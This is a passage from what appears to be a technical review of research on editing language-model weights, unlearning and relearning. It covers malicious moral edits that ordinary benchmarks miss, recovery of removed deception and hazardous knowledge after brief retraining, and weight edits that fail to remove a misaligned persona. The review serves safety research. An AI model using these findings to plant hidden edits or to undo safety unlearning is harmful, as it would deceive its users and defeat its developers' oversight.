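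The edit may simply have made the model favor one answer. Many of the scenarios ask for one of two verdicts, and Huang and colleagues balanced the datasets so that each verdict is correct about half the time. A model biased toward one verdict would therefore misjudge many scenarios where the other is correct, without having adopted a new moral view. Zhang and colleagues found little spillover of this kind between companies or people, but the keys for moral scenarios may resemble each other more than the keys for names do. Counting errors separately for each verdict would help distinguish a bias from a change of values. So would comparing the moral edits with factual edits of the same size, a comparison Huang and colleagues do not report.

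"Accuracy" is also a debatable term for some scenarios. In one, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak, and the benchmark lists refusal as the good action. An edited model that changed its answer would lose accuracy, but many people would not call the new answer immoral. The models also only answered questions about what they would do, and did not act on their choices.

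The ROME edits appeared to have small side effects in Llama-3-8B, changing scores on two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests by at most 1.2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues present this as a danger, because ordinary tests would not detect a malicious edit. However, the scores on one of the four tests, GSM8K, are suspect. They report that the unedited model solved 99.6% of its math problems while giving only a number as its answer. The slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B solved 77.1% in the tests of training-free task vectors described earlier. If the 99.6% score doesn't reflect the model's math ability, GSM8K would be poor at detecting damage here.

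Huang and colleagues also tested 20 frontier models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They put the new behavior into the prompt instead of editing weights, and found that recent models usually resisted malicious instructions. These tests did not measure how well the same models would resist weight edits.

### Finding and undoing an edit

If the original model is public, anyone can immediately detect a rank-one edit by comparing the two models' weights, and can undo it exactly.

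In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in which nobody has the original matrix or knows which fact changed. They edited single facts in four models with ROME and tried to recover the inserted answer from the weights alone. Their method feeds the model five meaningless tokens, puts an edited matrix in place, and trains the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the inserted answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method recovered the inserted answer from new ones with accuracy ranging from 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.4% for GPT-2 XL. Accuracy was only slightly lower for kinds of facts that the training had not included.

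One method for reversing an edit splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and ranks them by size, using the same decomposition as training-free task vectors. ROME's change is usually large compared with what the matrix already contains, so it should dominate the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (similarity 0.98). Deleting the few largest pieces should therefore remove the edit and leave most of the matrix intact. The table shows the best results on 310 edits.

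| Model | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Youssef and colleagues chose the number of pieces after seeing the results, but this hardly matters because the scores changed little between 10 and 15 pieces. The reversed Llama-3-8B models did about as well as the edited ones on six tests of language and knowledge.

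Deleting pieces of a matrix can also reveal whether it has been edited. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 Wikipedia passages with between 0 and 15 pieces deleted. An edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for an unedited one. The gap was smaller in Llama-3-8B, at 1.84 compared with 1.36.

All of these edits concerned facts. ROME uses the same formula to edit moral judgments, so an edit that makes cheating "creative" should leave a similar trace. But the reversal worked least well on Qwen2.5-7B, where the largest component resembled the edit less than in the GPT models, and about a quarter of the inserted answers remained after the reversal.

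## Whether edits survive further training

People who download an open model often fine-tune it for their own tasks, such as answering customers or summarizing contracts. If someone has already edited the weights, this training may unintentionally weaken the edit. Someone may also retrain the model deliberately to restore a behavior that an edit removed, which needs a separate test.

### Inserted facts after ordinary fine-tuning

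The most extensive measurements of how ordinary fine-tuning affects edits concern inserted facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) applied up to 10,000 edits at a time to models such as GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the models, mostly on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. Their editing methods included MEMIT, which spreads changes like ROME's over several layers, and AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to input directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. The table shows how accurately the models gave the inserted answers after 1,000 edits.

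| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

LoRA weakened the edits in all six cases. Full fine-tuning barely affected them in GPT-J but erased most of them in Llama-2. Cheng and colleagues describe the drop from 93.23% to 50.45% as the largest, although full fine-tuning lowered the same score to 24.36%.

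A LoRA adapter leaves the model's own weights frozen, so the edits were still intact when the scores in the LoRA column fell. The adapter had overridden them, and removing it would restore their full effect.

Fine-tuning strengthened a few edits. Full fine-tuning raised the score for MEMIT in GPT-2 XL by more than three points because some failed edits began to work. In one case, Cheng and colleagues had tried to make a model name English as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. They think edits made in the same batch had interfered with each other and that fine-tuning erased a conflicting one.

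The exact size of the losses is uncertain because two of the measures Cheng and colleagues report are hard to reconcile. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, they report that 25.27% of successful edits failed after LoRA. But accuracy fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, which would mean that at least 44% of successful edits failed if both measures counted the same thing. One of them may give credit for partly correct answers.

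### How unrelated training can undo an edit

AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama-2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit puts its edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, which fine-tuning can freely overwrite.

The arithmetic of training makes this doubtful. In its simplest form, a training step changes a matrix $W$ by

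$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,t^{\top},$$

where $t$ is the matrix's input on the training text, $g$ is the gradient at its output and $\eta$ is the step size. For another input $k$, the output therefore changes by $-\eta\,(t^{\top}k)\,g$. If $k$ is at a right angle to everything in the training text, that change is zero. Directions that ordinary text doesn't use should be the safest place in the matrix to store an edit.

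Changes in other layers are a more likely cause. This kind of edit responds to a key, the pattern of activations that identifies a subject. If training alters the earlier layers, the same name produces a different key, and the edited matrix may no longer respond to it. In a test on a different set of facts, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama-2 that they had not edited. The success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 100% to 60.3%, although the edited matrices had not changed.

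Cheng and colleagues report that training every layer did less harm, leaving 90.55% of the edits working. That would be strange, but the figure is identical to one of their results for GPT-2 XL, and their main results for Llama-2 give success rates of 48.6% to 56.9% after training every layer. The apparent anomaly may come from mixing results from the two models.

They also compared how far editing and fine-tuning moved the models' activations. Fine-tuning moved them much further, across all layers and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's. The edits that fine-tuning later erased had moved the activations less than the edits that survived.

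### Why learned facts last longer

Fine-tuning also makes models forget facts from their original training, so showing that edits are unusually fragile requires comparing them with those facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 50 false facts into GPT-2 XL and compared them with 100 facts the model already knew. They fine-tuned the edited models on web text, short factual statements, film reviews or instructions, after removing texts that shared keywords with the edited facts.

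The models still gave about 80% of the learned facts after editing, and fine-tuning left that figure almost unchanged, but edited facts generally faded more. ROME and MEMIT edits faded most after three of the four kinds of training, but ROME edits lasted best after training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits. A smaller set of experiments on Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

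During further training, the edited GPT-2 XL lost its inserted facts sooner than its learned facts, even though it gave the inserted answers with an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the learned ones. After one edit, for example, the model named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with a probability of 99.2%. That probability fell to 29.7% partway through the first pass over the training data, and by the end of the second pass Apple was no longer among the three most likely answers.

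The model now favored Intel, and Microsoft, the correct answer, did not return to the top three either. Wen and Zhang found that when an edit faded, the model usually switched to a related word instead of the original answer. Cheng and colleagues likewise saw an edited workplace change from Philadelphia to London, not back to Paris. If moral edits fade in the same way, a model that stops calling cheating "creativity" may not go back to calling it "dishonesty".

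Wen and Zhang suspect that edits are fragile because each is made in a single layer from a single phrasing, while a model learns ordinary facts from many phrasings and spreads them over many layers. To test part of this idea, they trained only five neighboring layers at a time. Training damaged the edits most when those layers surrounded the edited one, but the learned facts lasted about equally well wherever the trained layers were. When they edited layer 1 and trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, the edits lasted as well as the learned facts. This result also fits the explanation based on changing keys, because training the last layers cannot affect the input to a matrix near the start.

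Spreading an edit over more layers may not be enough to make it last. MEMIT changed six layers, yet its edits faded more than ROME's, though this could be because it also inserted ten facts at a time. Neither study tested directional ablation or task vectors, which change matrices throughout the model and should outlast ROME edits if the single-layer explanation is right.

### An erased secret

Relearning tests start with a model that has had a behavior or piece of knowledge removed. Most of them study unlearning (further training to make a model forget something) rather than edits computed by a formula, which affects how far their results apply to weight edits.

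Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran a small, controlled version of the test. They trained a model with 810,496 weights to complete a sentence with a secret number, then used targeted training to erase the number from different parts of the model. They retrained each version on the secret and counted the steps until it gave the number with a probability above 90%.

The secret returned after one step in the version with altered value matrices, which determine what attention heads pass on. It took two steps with altered embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each character, and three with altered MLPs, whether or not the value matrices were also altered. The unedited model took two steps.

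The unedited model is a puzzling baseline, because it had already learned the secret and should have needed no training steps. Rupa and Andy also did not include a model that had never learned the secret, and a model this small might memorize any short string in a few steps. The results show that the erasure gave no useful protection against retraining, but not how much of the secret was left.

Unrelated training had no such effect. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned the edited model for 50 steps on ordinary text, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%.

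### What a probe can still read

Throughout the relearning test, a probe distinguished the secret sentence from other text with 100% accuracy. But each model had only one secret, so the probe could succeed by recognizing that particular sentence. Rupa and Andy therefore trained a second model on nine secrets and tested whether a probe built from eight of them could identify the ninth, which would require it to detect something that memorized texts have in common.

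The probe again reached 100% accuracy, even after a MEMIT edit had lowered the probability of the secrets from 97.8% to less than 0.01%. This is direct evidence about a weight edit, but Rupa and Andy report no relearning test for the edited model. The probe's best accuracy was only 66.1% on a model that had never memorized the secrets. A copy of the original model trained to imitate this clean model stopped giving the secrets, but the probe still reached 92.2% on it, so the copy retained a trace that the clean model lacked.

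A trace of this kind isn't necessarily what produces the behavior. In Pythia-70M, a small public model that can recite software licenses, Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from the activations at one layer. The probe's signal fell sharply at that layer, but the model kept reciting the licenses, and later layers partly rebuilt the signal. A successful probe shows that information survived an edit, but finding out whether the model can easily use it again takes a relearning test.

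An unsuccessful probe can also mislead, by making a signal seem erased when it is still present. One of Rupa and Andy's training methods left a probe on Pythia-70M with 0% accuracy at the last layer. Swapping that probe's two answers would make it always right, whereas an erased signal would give about 50% accuracy. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result for randomly shuffled labels.

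### Facts that come back together

A test that reteaches a model the forgotten facts supplies the information it is meant to detect. A stronger test retrains the model on some of those facts and measures whether it can recall the others, which the retraining data do not contain.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this test on two models with about 3 billion weights, after training them to forget facts about celebrities. Retraining Llama-3.2 on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised its accuracy on the rest from zero to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. The methods at the upper end of that range must have left the facts in the weights in some form.

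Yang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of an unlearned answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability. Unlearning had relatively little effect on the influence of neurons that supported the answers, which suggests that it had not erased the facts. The larger change was that other neurons now lowered the answers' probability. Later training can weaken this suppression and expose the facts again.

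When a penalty discouraged such opposing neurons during unlearning, retraining on a tenth of the facts brought back only 15% of the rest in Llama-3.2 and 5% in Qwen-2.5. This supports the explanation that these neurons are why unlearned facts return.

Yang and colleagues also retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. With the standard unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose to between 14% and 33% in Llama-3.2 and between 18% and 64% in Qwen-2.5. They had stopped the unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, about the rate for random choice, so some of the smaller recoveries may be guesses, but 64% is too high to explain that way. Unlike the secret in the tiny model, some forgotten knowledge returns after unrelated training.

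### Ten examples of deception

If further training brings back removed facts that weren't in the training examples, this suggests the edit left those facts in the model. The same test gives weaker evidence for a behavior that returns on new questions, because a few examples can teach a model a general habit.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When a system prompt told the models to please the user, they often endorsed a false belief that they rejected in a neutral conversation. Tang and Khanna removed this behavior by training the models to give the same answers under pressure as they gave without pressure. They then retrained the models on ten deceptive answers and tested them on other questions.

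| Share of answers flagged as deceptive | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After unlearning | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Then ten examples from the unlearning data | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Or ten examples on new questions | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| Hardened unlearning, then ten examples from the unlearning data | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Hardened unlearning, then ten examples on new questions | 3.7% | 9.7% |

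Retraining on just ten examples undid ordinary unlearning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the retrained model deceived more often than the original had. Tang and Khanna also developed a method that preserved more of the models' ability to follow legitimate instructions, but retraining on ten examples undid its effect almost as completely.

For a baseline, they gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions those models had answered honestly before. QwQ then gave deceptive answers to 44% of these questions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill to 31%. Some of the deception that returned in the unlearned models was therefore probably new learning, but their higher rates suggest that much of it was recovery. The comparison isn't exact, because the original models already had the behavior and the baseline covered only questions on which they hadn't shown it.

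The hardened version simulated an attack during unlearning. At each step, a program briefly retrained a copy of the model to deceive, calculated how to make that copy honest again, and applied the correction to the real model. This protected both models against attacks that used ten examples, but failed in QwQ when the attack used twenty-five. When a real attack used three times the learning rate of the simulated one, deception returned to 72.9% in QwQ and 49.5% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

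Ordinary unlearning made the models less likely to follow legitimate instructions in system prompts, and hardening reduced this further. The original QwQ followed 94.2% of these instructions, compared with 74.8% after ordinary unlearning and 70.6% after hardening. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the figures were 82.4%, 54.8% and 45.0%.

By contrast, 100 steps of training on the models' own honest answers to related questions barely affected the removal of deception. Afterwards, the deception rate was 2.2% in QwQ and 5.8% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill. A developer who tested the unlearned models only with harmless fine-tuning would have concluded that the removal was durable.

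### Dominant directions and the cost of relearning

A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations across texts, while thousands of others each account for very little. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, call these dominant and minor components, and argue that unlearning fails because it mostly changes the dominant ones.

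They measured the activations of Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning ($h_o$), after it ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$). For each direction $v_k$, they calculated how much of the change relearning had reversed:

$$R_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)^{\top}v_k}{(h_u-h_o)^{\top}v_k}.$$

A value of 1 means that the activations returned fully along that direction, and 0 means that they did not return at all. Unlearning had changed the dominant directions most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions.

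This happens because, by the earlier training formula, a step on one text changes the output for another in proportion to $t^{\top}k$, the overlap between their inputs. Texts overlap most along the dominant directions, so their training steps add up there. Along a minor direction, the inputs' components are small and vary from text to text, so the steps tend to cancel out.

Xiao and colleagues make this precise with two theorems about a simplified, linear model of training. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the activations along direction $k$. One theorem says that the squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. The other says that after $T$ steps of relearning,

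$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one. After five steps, relearning has reversed 99.3% of the change along the dominant direction and 4.9% along the minor one. Reversing 90% takes three steps for the dominant direction and about 230 for the minor one. The theorem assumes that the relearning texts vary along the same dominant directions as the original ones, which is likely when both concern the same subject.

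If the argument is right, unlearning that avoids the dominant directions should last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, retraining on 80% of the questions and testing on the rest. They removed the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, each training update, or both.

| Dominant directions removed from | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
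|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| The objective | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| The updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 57.6%, so relearning almost fully reversed ordinary unlearning. Changing the objective alone helped little, which suggests that training can still use dominant directions even when the objective ignores them. Combining the two changes helped most and barely lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

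### Damage that looks like resistance

That last check is essential because a model that has lost its general abilities will also fail to relearn, and someone who measured only the forgotten material could mistake the failure for a successful removal.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which had unlearned hazardous knowledge by a different method. Five of the methods had changed how the model handled that subject while mostly preserving how it handled unrelated text. Retraining raised the accuracy of these five models by 6 to 30 percentage points. Three other models regained at most 1.2 points, but this doesn't show that their unlearning resisted retraining, because it had also damaged their ability to predict ordinary text, raising their perplexity to roughly 100 to 1,000 times that of the original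 model.

The remaining three models gained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, so they had little to regain. A small rise after relearning is therefore informative only if the removal worked and the model still functions.

A weight edit can also make a model resist relearning a behavior by damaging the model's general ability to learn. The Qwen model that Steer2Edit left incoherent might well have resisted relearning only because it could no longer do much at all. One way to check for this is to try teaching the edited model an unrelated behavior with the same number of examples. If it can't learn that either, its failure to relearn the original behavior isn't evidence that the edit removed it.

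### What carries over to weight edits

The theorem about unlearning applies only to changes made by gradient training. An edit computed from a formula can target any direction, dominant or minor, and does not stop as soon as the outputs look right. Directional ablation deletes part of each matrix's output, so it does not need to build up neurons that oppose a behavior.

The theorem about relearning is more relevant because it concerns the retraining, not how the original change was made. Many edits use the difference between a model's mean activations on two kinds of text. If that difference is large and the relearning data include both kinds, the activations will vary strongly along its direction, so the theorem predicts that retraining will quickly undo the edit.

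The algebra of directional ablation also suggests that further training can undo the edit. The edit stops every matrix from writing along a direction $r$, but it does not change how later layers respond to $r$. If writing along $r$ would reduce the error on the relearning examples, the gradient $g$ has a component along $r$, and the first training step starts to restore the model's ability to write along $r$.

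The small matrix used earlier to illustrate ablation shows this. With $r=(0.8,0.6)$, its edited version turned the input $t=(1,1)$ into $(0.6,-0.8)$, which has no component along $r$. Suppose that the gradient at the output is $g=(-1,0)$ and the step size is 0.5. Then one step gives

$$W't-\eta\,(t^{\top}t)\,g=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}-0.5\times2\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

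The component along $r$ is now 0.8, compared with 3 before the edit. The edit doesn't prevent further training from restoring this component, though this example doesn't show how many steps a real model would need.

Few experiments directly test whether these edits survive further training. The robot experiment described earlier tested a subtracted task vector, and the skill came back. None of the fine-tuning and relearning experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Wen and Zhang, Rupa and Andy, Yang and colleagues, Tang and Khanna, Xiao and colleagues or Ataee and Triantafillou used a model changed only by ablation, a stored steering vector or merging.

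Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, come closer. They identified the directions that carry hazardous knowledge in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and removed the parts of those directions that did not overlap with useful abilities. For a matrix $W$, their formula is

$$W'=W\,(I-\lambda\,QQ^{\top}),$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the directions to remove and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because the projection is on the right of $W$, the edited matrix ignores those directions in its input, whereas ordinary directional ablation stops a matrix from writing them to its output. In Qwen3-8B, the full method lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance.

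Das and Roy report that the knowledge returned more slowly than after other unlearning methods, but that enough retraining could restore part of it. After applying the projection formula, they also trained the models to suppress whatever knowledge remained, so the slower return could come from that training rather than the projection. Relearning tests on the models before and after that training would show how much each contributed.

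## Three weight edits that failed to remove a misaligned persona

Most tests that distinguish removal from suppression have used models changed by further training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested edits computed by formula. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer chat model with a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, and three misaligned versions of it from the set of model organisms described earlier. Deleting a small part of the model's activations during fine-tuning completely prevented broad misalignment, but three attempts to delete a similar structure from the weights had almost no effect.

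### A persona found before any bad training

A persona here is the kind of speaker a text seems to come from, such as a reckless adviser or a careful one. Nadaf wanted to know whether the original model already represented such speakers in a form that bad fine-tuning could exploit. The extraction therefore used only the original model and involved no training:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
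2. It reads that same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. At each layer, a program averages the activations over the answer's tokens in both readings and subtracts the "careful" average from the "reckless" one.

The answer's tokens were identical in the two readings, so the difference must come from the description of the speaker. This isolates the description better than comparing good answers with bad ones, which also differ in wording and tone. However, a model might represent the description without acting on it, so the extraction alone doesn't show that the difference affects behavior.

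Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and programming), which gave 288 difference vectors per field across 24 middle layers. Singular value decomposition reduced them to the four directions that best summarize them. All combinations of those four directions form a subspace, much as two directions define a plane.

If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold the four directions from two fields, their overlap is

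$$\frac14\,\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b\rVert^2,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. The average over the six pairs of fields was 0.513. Two random subspaces of this size would average 4/5120, or 0.00078, so the four fields share far more than chance would produce.

A common writing style could also cause such an overlap. Nadaf repeated the extraction with contrasts of style, such as formal against casual, and those subspaces overlapped across fields even more (0.801). This is expected, because formal writing is much the same in medicine and in programming. The persona and style subspaces overlapped by only 0.182, so although a reckless speaker writes a little differently, most of the persona subspace represents something other than style.

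Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through assistant training, so the subspace could come from that stage or from the earlier training on ordinary text. Repeating the extraction on the base model would help to decide between the two, but Nadaf did not do this.

### Prevention, injection and removal at run time

For the experiments on behavior, Nadaf built a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and saved the subspaces before training any model. The main fine-tuning data were risky financial advice. Nadaf deleted each layer's subspace from its activations throughout training and stopped the deletion before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned.

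| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | Same operation with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model normally | 27.7% | – |
| Deleted the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Injected its main direction into the original model, at the highest usable dose | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Deleted it at run time from an already misaligned model (27.9% before) | 17.7% | 28.2% |

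The prevention result also held for the extreme sports data (0.0%, against 25.9% without the deletion) and after a second pass through the financial data (0.02%, against 25.3%). The subspace overlaps a direction associated with the model's assistant character, but disrupting that character does not seem to explain the result, because deleting only the part of the subspace at a right angle to that direction also gave 0.0%.

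The random control is weaker than it appears. It matched the number of directions and the layers, but four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of a model's activity, and the persona directions carry much more. The control shows that not every deletion prevents misalignment, but deleting some other heavily used subspace might work as well.

Prevention also removed the behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The normally trained model gave bad financial advice in 90.2% of the relevant tests, and the model trained without the subspace never did. The model may have lost only the tendency to misbehave, or it may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all, which it would need to write a villain's dialogue. Nadaf had a test of that ability but did not run it on this model. The financial result can't distinguish between these possibilities because it relied on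 the same alignment score as the main result, and a model that scores well everywhere will appear to have lost its bad advice.

Nadaf injected the main persona direction into the original model's activations at all three layers. A dose of 0.30 means the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer. As the dose rose from 0.10 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At 0.50 the model produced mostly nonsense, though 87% of the few coherent answers were misaligned. Cao and colleagues saw a similar rise in misalignment and collapse into nonsense with vectors from already fine-tuned models, whereas Nadaf's direction came from a model that had no bad training.

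Deleting the subspace at run time from an already misaligned model removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Either the trained model can express misalignment by other routes, or deletion at three layers is too weak once training has finished. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the same directions can matter in activations but not in weights

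Nadaf also tried to prevent misalignment during fine-tuning by training only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removing the persona subspace from each gradient before updating the weights. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the same training without this filter. When the filter instead allowed changes only within the subspace, the rate was 11.5%.

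A model with a two-number residual stream shows how this can happen. Let the persona direction be $r=(1,0)$, and suppose that fine-tuning makes an early matrix add $(0,2)$ to the stream. A later layer, which fine-tuning hasn't changed, copies the second number into the first:

$$(0,2)+(2,0)=(2,2).$$

The stream now has a persona component of 2. Removing $r$ from the early matrix's change does nothing, because $(0,2)$ has no component along $r$. Removing $r$ from the activations after the later layer gives $(0,2)$ and eliminates the persona. Training can therefore turn on a persona by writing along directions quite different from $r$, which the rest of the network converts into a component along $r$.

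This is the most likely reason the three weight edits failed. Each edit took directions found in activations and used the projection formula for directional ablation to remove them from the outputs of certain matrices.

### The three edits

Nadaf did not have the edited models write answers for a judge to score. The measurements use the relative probability of two prepared answers to a question $q$, a misaligned one, $a^{+}$, and an aligned one of similar length, $a^{-}$:

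$$M=\log p(a^{+}\mid q)-\log p(a^{-}\mid q).$$

This margin is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a rise of one nat makes the misaligned answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one. The original model's average margin was −79 nats, a very strong preference for aligned answers. The margin can detect changes too small to show in written answers, so a change in it may not affect what the model would write.

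**Separating the disposition from the ability to portray it.** This edit was meant to delete a model's tendency to be misaligned without harming its ability to write a villainous character. Nadaf extracted one set of directions by describing the assistant itself as misaligned or aligned, and another by having a helpful assistant quote either a villain or a neutral character. Removing the second set from the first left more than 98% of the disposition's main direction at each layer, so the two sets looked separate. Nadaf then deleted what remained of the first set from six matrices of the original model, two in each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

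The edit lowered the margin for broad misalignment by 0.23 nats and the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46, whereas a selective edit would have lowered the broad margin more. The difference was not statistically significant, though the test could have missed a modest real effect. The measurements did respond to other edits. Deleting the main direction for portraying villains lowered the portrayal margin by 0.80 nats and the broad margin by only 0.05.

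**Subtracting the persona from a misaligned adapter.** Of the three edits, only this one was made to models that were already misaligned. Nadaf combined the persona directions from the three layers into one set of 12, then removed them from the medical, financial and sports adapters' changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream.

Fine-tuning had raised the broad margin by about 30 nats in each model. The subtraction lowered it by 0.03 nats in the medical model, 0.15 in the financial model and 0.09 in the sports model, undoing at most about 0.5% of the rise. In the medical and sports models, the subtraction reduced bad advice in the trained field more than it reduced broad misalignment.

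The edit was bound to do little, because it subtracted only 0.3% of the weight change. If that figure refers to squared size, fine-tuning had hardly favored the persona directions, since 12 directions out of 5,120 would contain 0.23% of a change spread evenly over all of them.

**Deleting the persona from the original model's weights.** For the last edit, Nadaf deleted the same 12 directions from the six matrices of the original model, aiming to produce a model that would resist misalignment. The edited model still predicted ordinary text with a perplexity of 17.3, but Nadaf reports no figure for the unedited model, so this rules out only severe damage. Nadaf then put the edited model through a test designed to distinguish removal from suppression.

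### Testing for removal with rising doses

A relearning test measures how much retraining brings a behavior back. Nadaf's test measures how hard someone has to push the activations instead, and it requires no training:

1. Inject the main persona direction into the unedited model at doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30, and measure the margin on 75 prompts at each dose.
2. Find the onset, the lowest dose at which the margin is more than 4 nats above its level at dose zero.
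3. Do the same with the edited model, measuring from its own level at dose zero.
4. Repeat the original extraction on the edited model, in case the persona has moved to different directions, and inject what it finds.
5. Inject a random direction, to check that the effect is specific to the persona.

If an edit had removed the persona, the onset would have come at a higher dose, perhaps above the highest one tested, and the margin would have climbed more slowly. Repeating the extraction would have yielded no comparable direction anywhere else.

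| Model | Injected direction | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Original persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona direction extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Unedited | Persona direction extracted again after the edit | 63.2 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random direction | 1.1 | Never reached |

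The edited model reached onset at the same dose as the unedited one and responded about 21% more strongly to each unit of dose. About 97% of the structure Nadaf extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf concludes that the edit at most suppressed the persona.

The conclusion that this edit achieved nothing useful is sound, but the test is less informative about weight edits in general. One reason is the route of the injection. The edit limits what six matrices write, while the injection puts the persona direction straight into the stream, where every later layer can read it. A layer that reads the stream through a matrix $R$ receives

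$$R(x+\alpha s\,u)=Rx+\alpha s\,Ru,$$

where $u$ is the persona direction, $\alpha$ the dose and $s$ the typical size of an activation. The edit changes neither $R$ nor $u$, so the layer's direct response to the injection stays the same. Even an edit that stopped every matrix in the model from writing along $u$ would probably fail this test.

The 97% figure has a similarly simple explanation. Nadaf edited only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream (two in each of the 48 layers), so the other 90 could still write along the persona directions. The structure may have stayed in the activations throughout instead of forming again after the edit.

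The comparison also sets an unusual standard for removal. Nadaf edited the original model, so an equal onset dose means that the edited model is as easy to push toward misalignment as a model that never had the behavior. For a repaired misaligned model, that would be a success. Even the most complete repair, deleting the misaligned adapter, only restores the original model, whose onset dose is 0.15. The result therefore shows only that the edit did not make a sound model harder to corrupt. To test a repair, Nadaf would have to edit one of the misaligned models and compare its onset dose with the original's. A lower dose would indicate suppression, and an equal dose would be evidence of removal.

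The onset also doesn't mark the point where a model starts to misbehave visibly. A shift of four nats multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer over the aligned one by about 55, but the aligned answer was still more likely on average at every dose tested. At a dose of 0.15, a judge rated only 0.3% of the unedited model's written answers as misaligned.

### A return under a trigger prompt

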